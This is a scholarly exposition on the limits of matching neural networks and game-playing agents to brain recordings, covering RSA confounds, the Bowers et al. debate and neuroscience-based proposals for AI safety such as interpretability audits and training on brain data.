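Even a feature the agent uses may be hard to name, because neuroscientists may disagree about what the brain area does. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, see this as the main problem in comparing networks with human vision. We can't tell what would prove a model wrong unless we know which human functions it should reproduce. For example, a layer that matched the medial prefrontal signal from the parcel experiments might track subgoals, or it might respond to any event worth learning from.

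Different mechanisms can also produce the same pattern of distances between situations, which is all that RSA measures. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marin Dujmović and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such a match. Dujmović's group added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects, in a position that depended on the object's category, and trained a network to classify the photographs. The network could succeed by finding the patch and ignoring the object. Its RSA score against recordings from macaque IT depended on where the patches were, and for some positions it equalled the score of networks trained on ordinary photographs.

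In an invented example, the distance between IT's responses is 0.3 for cars and planes, 0.8 for cars and faces, and 0.9 for planes and faces. The patch for faces is at the left edge of the picture, with the patch for cars 8 units to its right and the patch for planes 9 units to its right. The distances between the patches are then 1, 8 and 9, in the same order as the distances in IT. A network whose activations encode only the position of the patch would have a perfect rank correlation with IT without processing the objects at all.

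Cues often occur together in ordinary experiments, even when no one has arranged it. In photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, and many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. For example, people call a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin a cat. In a game where every deadly square is orange, a layer that detects orange and a brain area that registers danger would group situations in the same way. Telling them apart would require a level in which some orange squares are safe.

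Finally, a layer's position does not show how abstract its representations are. Inserting ten earlier layers that only copy their input would turn layer 3 into layer 13 without changing what it represents. Researchers have to measure abstraction directly, as Cross and colleagues did when they compared the filters within one layer.

The order may also fail to replicate. Bowers and colleagues report that Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), using a more powerful fMRI design, did not find the usual order for pictures of familiar objects. Only the early layers matched well, and only with V1. For unfamiliar objects, no layer of any network matched well.

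### Whether a good predictor is an explanation

Bowers and colleagues argue that prediction shows little about mechanism without controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis. Prediction-based experiments score a model on its average success over many varied images. Even a perfect average score would not show whether a network recognises cats by shape or texture, and a poor score would not show what to fix.

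The critics' main target is Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. When they published their critique, its ranking for inferior temporal cortex (IT) rested on five studies of three monkeys in total. Models' scores on its two V1 datasets correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on one of these datasets, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the other, which put it outside the top 110.

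Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in a 2023 paper on inference from networks to brains, give the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts a mechanical one. Clocks with the same mechanism would predict each other, but successful prediction does not show that they have the same mechanism. A failed prediction does show that the mechanisms differ, if a shared mechanism implies that the prediction would hold under the condition tested. If both clocks are left alone for a month, the mechanical one will run down while the digital one keeps going, a difference that their match on ordinary days could not reveal.

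Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) wrote one of several replies published alongside the article. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, they describe networks as a language in which researchers can express many hypotheses, so one network's failure refutes only the hypothesis it expresses. They draw on Adrien Doerig and colleagues, who describe the field as a research programme called neuroconnectionism. By the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard, such a programme is progressive if researchers keep producing testable hypotheses and learn from failures. The discovery that networks rely on texture, for example, led to training methods that make them rely more on larger-scale structure.

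Golan and colleagues also see no need to choose between large benchmarks and controlled experiments. Controlled experiments can answer precise questions but can miss what matters in natural conditions, whereas large sets of natural images cover those conditions but may not distinguish between mechanisms. The two can be combined by showing people stimuli for which two models make different predictions.

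In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model that can process images. They propose turning the psychological findings in Bowers's article into new benchmarks. On the first benchmark they built, some networks already came within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two of the other studies had tested networks without collecting human data for comparison.

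In two 2024 papers titled *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that a model can describe a mechanism at a chosen level of detail without copying every detail of the neurons. The model has to be detailed enough to run, and researchers should map it onto a brain by the same rules they use to map one brain onto another. On this view, a mechanical clock and a digital clock share a mechanism at a coarse level, since both count regular ticks and display the total, but not at the level of gears and circuits. Someone who claims that an agent and a brain area work alike should therefore specify the level of detail.

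Their second argument for inferring a shared mechanism from skill is the contravariance principle. Many systems can solve an easy task, but fewer can solve a hard one, so two systems that both solve a hard task should resemble each other more. Höfling and colleagues note that for many years better performance went with closer matches to the brain, but that this trend has recently broken down. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that networks' strategies diverge further from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. The principle may still hold for tasks harder than naming photographs, but it only gives a reason to expect a match, which still has to be tested.

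Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Katherine Hermann and colleagues make a similar case in another of the published replies. To sit on a chair, a person needs to know its shape and position but not its texture, so a network that learned to act might come to rely on shape. This is a reason to study agents, though nobody has yet shown that acting makes a network's mechanisms more humanlike.

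In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that networks will play an important part in modelling vision. They also examine Sexton and Love's test, which replaced a layer's activations with a mapping of brain activity. The replacement cut the network's accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 10 in one dataset, and from about 58 to under 2 in the other. Accuracy stayed above chance, but such a weak effect is poor evidence that the brain area and the layer perform the same function.

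The debate is about whether networks explain brains, but a claim about an agent uses the brain to explain the network. The defenders' most practical argument is that neuroscientists may reasonably use an imperfect network because no better model of visual cortex exists. That argument does not apply here, because someone studying an agent can inspect and change every weight in the agent itself.

### What a match adds to interpretability

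Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Botos and colleagues point out that it usually studies one system in isolation, and that brain recordings can provide a point of comparison from another intelligent system doing the same task. If people's frontal activity persists while they fetch a key, researchers can look for a state in the agent that persists during the same part of the task. Researchers can also use a match to narrow the search, for example by starting with the five layers of a 40-layer model that best predict that frontal activity.

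An encoding model is in effect a probe whose target is the activity of a brain area. An ordinary probe needs a label that the researcher has thought of in advance, such as "this cell breaks a rule". Because an encoding model uses brain activity instead, it may point to information in the agent that nobody thought to look for, but the researcher then has to work out what that information is. Ablation shows that the agent depends on a part, but not what the part represents.

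*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists interventions that are easy in networks and mostly impossible in brains. Researchers can copy activations from one input into the processing of another, push activations in a chosen direction, or delete and swap whole layers. They can also record every activation without noise. These tools let researchers test a network directly, so a correlation with brain activity is best used to choose what to test.

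A match can't show which level controls the agent's actions, because in most game studies the agent only watches a person play. Testing control requires an intervention like those Rodrigues and Kang made on HRM.

A match also does not show what the agent aims at. Suppose one unit in layer 3 has activation v, which rises as the agent nears a key that it seeks. A second agent is identical except that it avoids the key and its unit has activation −v. If ridge regression gives the first unit a weight of b, it gives the second a weight of −b. The predictions vb and (−v)(−b) are equal, and so are the penalties λb², so the two agents get the same score. RSA with straight-line distances also gives them the same score, because |v₁ − v₂| = |(−v₁) − (−v₂)|. Real agents with opposite aims would differ in other ways too, but the score would not show which one seeks the key.

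Researchers can learn more about aims from the agent's own value estimates. If these estimates are consistent, the prediction error is zero, and rearranging its formula gives the reward that they imply for each step:

r = V(s) − γV(s′).

Suppose an agent's value estimate is 0.8 just before it picks up a key and 0.5 just after, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The implied reward is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, so the estimates imply that the pickup itself is rewarding, even if the developers intended only the door to give a reward. Errors in the estimates would distort this figure, so researchers should check it against the agent's choices.

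A match also does not show how the agent will behave in new conditions. The regression describes how two systems varied together in the situations where researchers recorded them, and the Mario scores collapsed after a change of level. Even a match that held after such a change would not show what the agent does when a rule reverses or a reward disappears.

### Proposals for AI safety

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues review eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer and sort most of them by three aims: robustness (a system copes with unexpected inputs), specification (it does what people intend) and assurance (people can verify this). Models of sensory systems might improve robustness, and fine-tuning on brain data might help with both robustness and specification. Their proposal for interpretability falls under assurance and borrows neuroscientists' methods, such as searching for the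 stimuli that drive a unit most strongly.

Interpretability can be used to audit a model or to correct it. Auditors look inside the model for problems that behavioural tests might miss, for example to tell ignorance from deception. Correction means steering the model away from a fault or removing the component that causes it. Neither use requires the model to resemble a brain. An auditor could apply a neuroscientist's methods to an agent whose layers match no brain area.

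Another proposal is to work out the brain's loss functions (the quantities that learning reduces) and rewards, and build them into AI. This would make brain comparisons relevant to an agent's aims, but Mineault and colleagues doubt that current comparisons are sensitive enough. They cite stagnating brain scores as a sign that matching networks to brains cannot identify a loss function.

The recordings may also come from the wrong part of the brain. Mineault and colleagues summarise a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who estimates that 96 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, learns its contents from scratch. On this theory, human goals ultimately come from innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Most matches with game-playing agents involve cortex, so if Byrnes is right, they provide little evidence about the source of human motives. Even a close match to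 a human brain would not guarantee safety, since people are biased and fight wars. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying selected properties, such as robust perception and cooperation.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose using brain data to train models. The title refers to abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own progress or switching strategy. They would supplement ordinary training data with estimates from cognitive models, records of how people work through a task (such as eye movements or thinking aloud), and brain recordings paired with behaviour. They cite studies in which fine-tuning on brain activity improved audio and video models on other tasks.

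Suitable recordings are scarce. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola surveyed 21 datasets with many hours of scanning per person and found them heavily skewed towards vision and language, which AI already handles well. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of well-labelled data as a first milestone, and using games as a convenient way to do it. The scans by Tomov's group contain about 29 hours of play in total, and the Mario recordings about 75.

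Training an agent on brain data would make a match less informative, because a network that has learned to predict frontal activity will match frontal activity. Researchers would then have to test the match on people, tasks and brain areas left out of the training, and look for a benefit that does not depend on the brain score, such as better recovery from mistakes.

### From results to conclusions

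The conclusions in this table assume that the result has passed the controls for timing, number of features and button presses.

| Result obtained | Conclusion allowed | Conclusion not allowed | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer best predicts an area | The layer contains information that varies with the area's activity | The agent uses that information | Delete the matching directions and compare the effect on play with deleting random ones |
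| A layer and an area have similar RSA distances | They group the recorded situations alike | They rely on the same cues | Build levels in which the likely cues come apart, such as colour and danger |
| The best layer moves later from early to late areas | The two orders agree for this task and these recordings | Later layers are more abstract, or both systems go through the same steps | Change irrelevant details and measure which layers stay the same; run the analysis on a flat rival |
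| Very different models score equally well | Each may serve as a tool for predicting the recordings | The brain shares the design of a favoured model | Scan people in situations where the models' predictions differ most |
| A probe finds the current subgoal in the upper level | Information about the subgoal is available there | The upper level directs the lower one | Insert the upper level's state from a moment with another subgoal |
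| Removing the levels lowers both performance and brain match | The levels may support both | The match depends on the levels in particular | Degrade an intact copy until it plays equally badly, and score it again |
| The agent plays like people and predicts their brain activity | It is a good candidate model of those players in those games | It shares their aims, or will act as they would elsewhere | Reverse a rule or remove a reward, and compare what people and the agent do |
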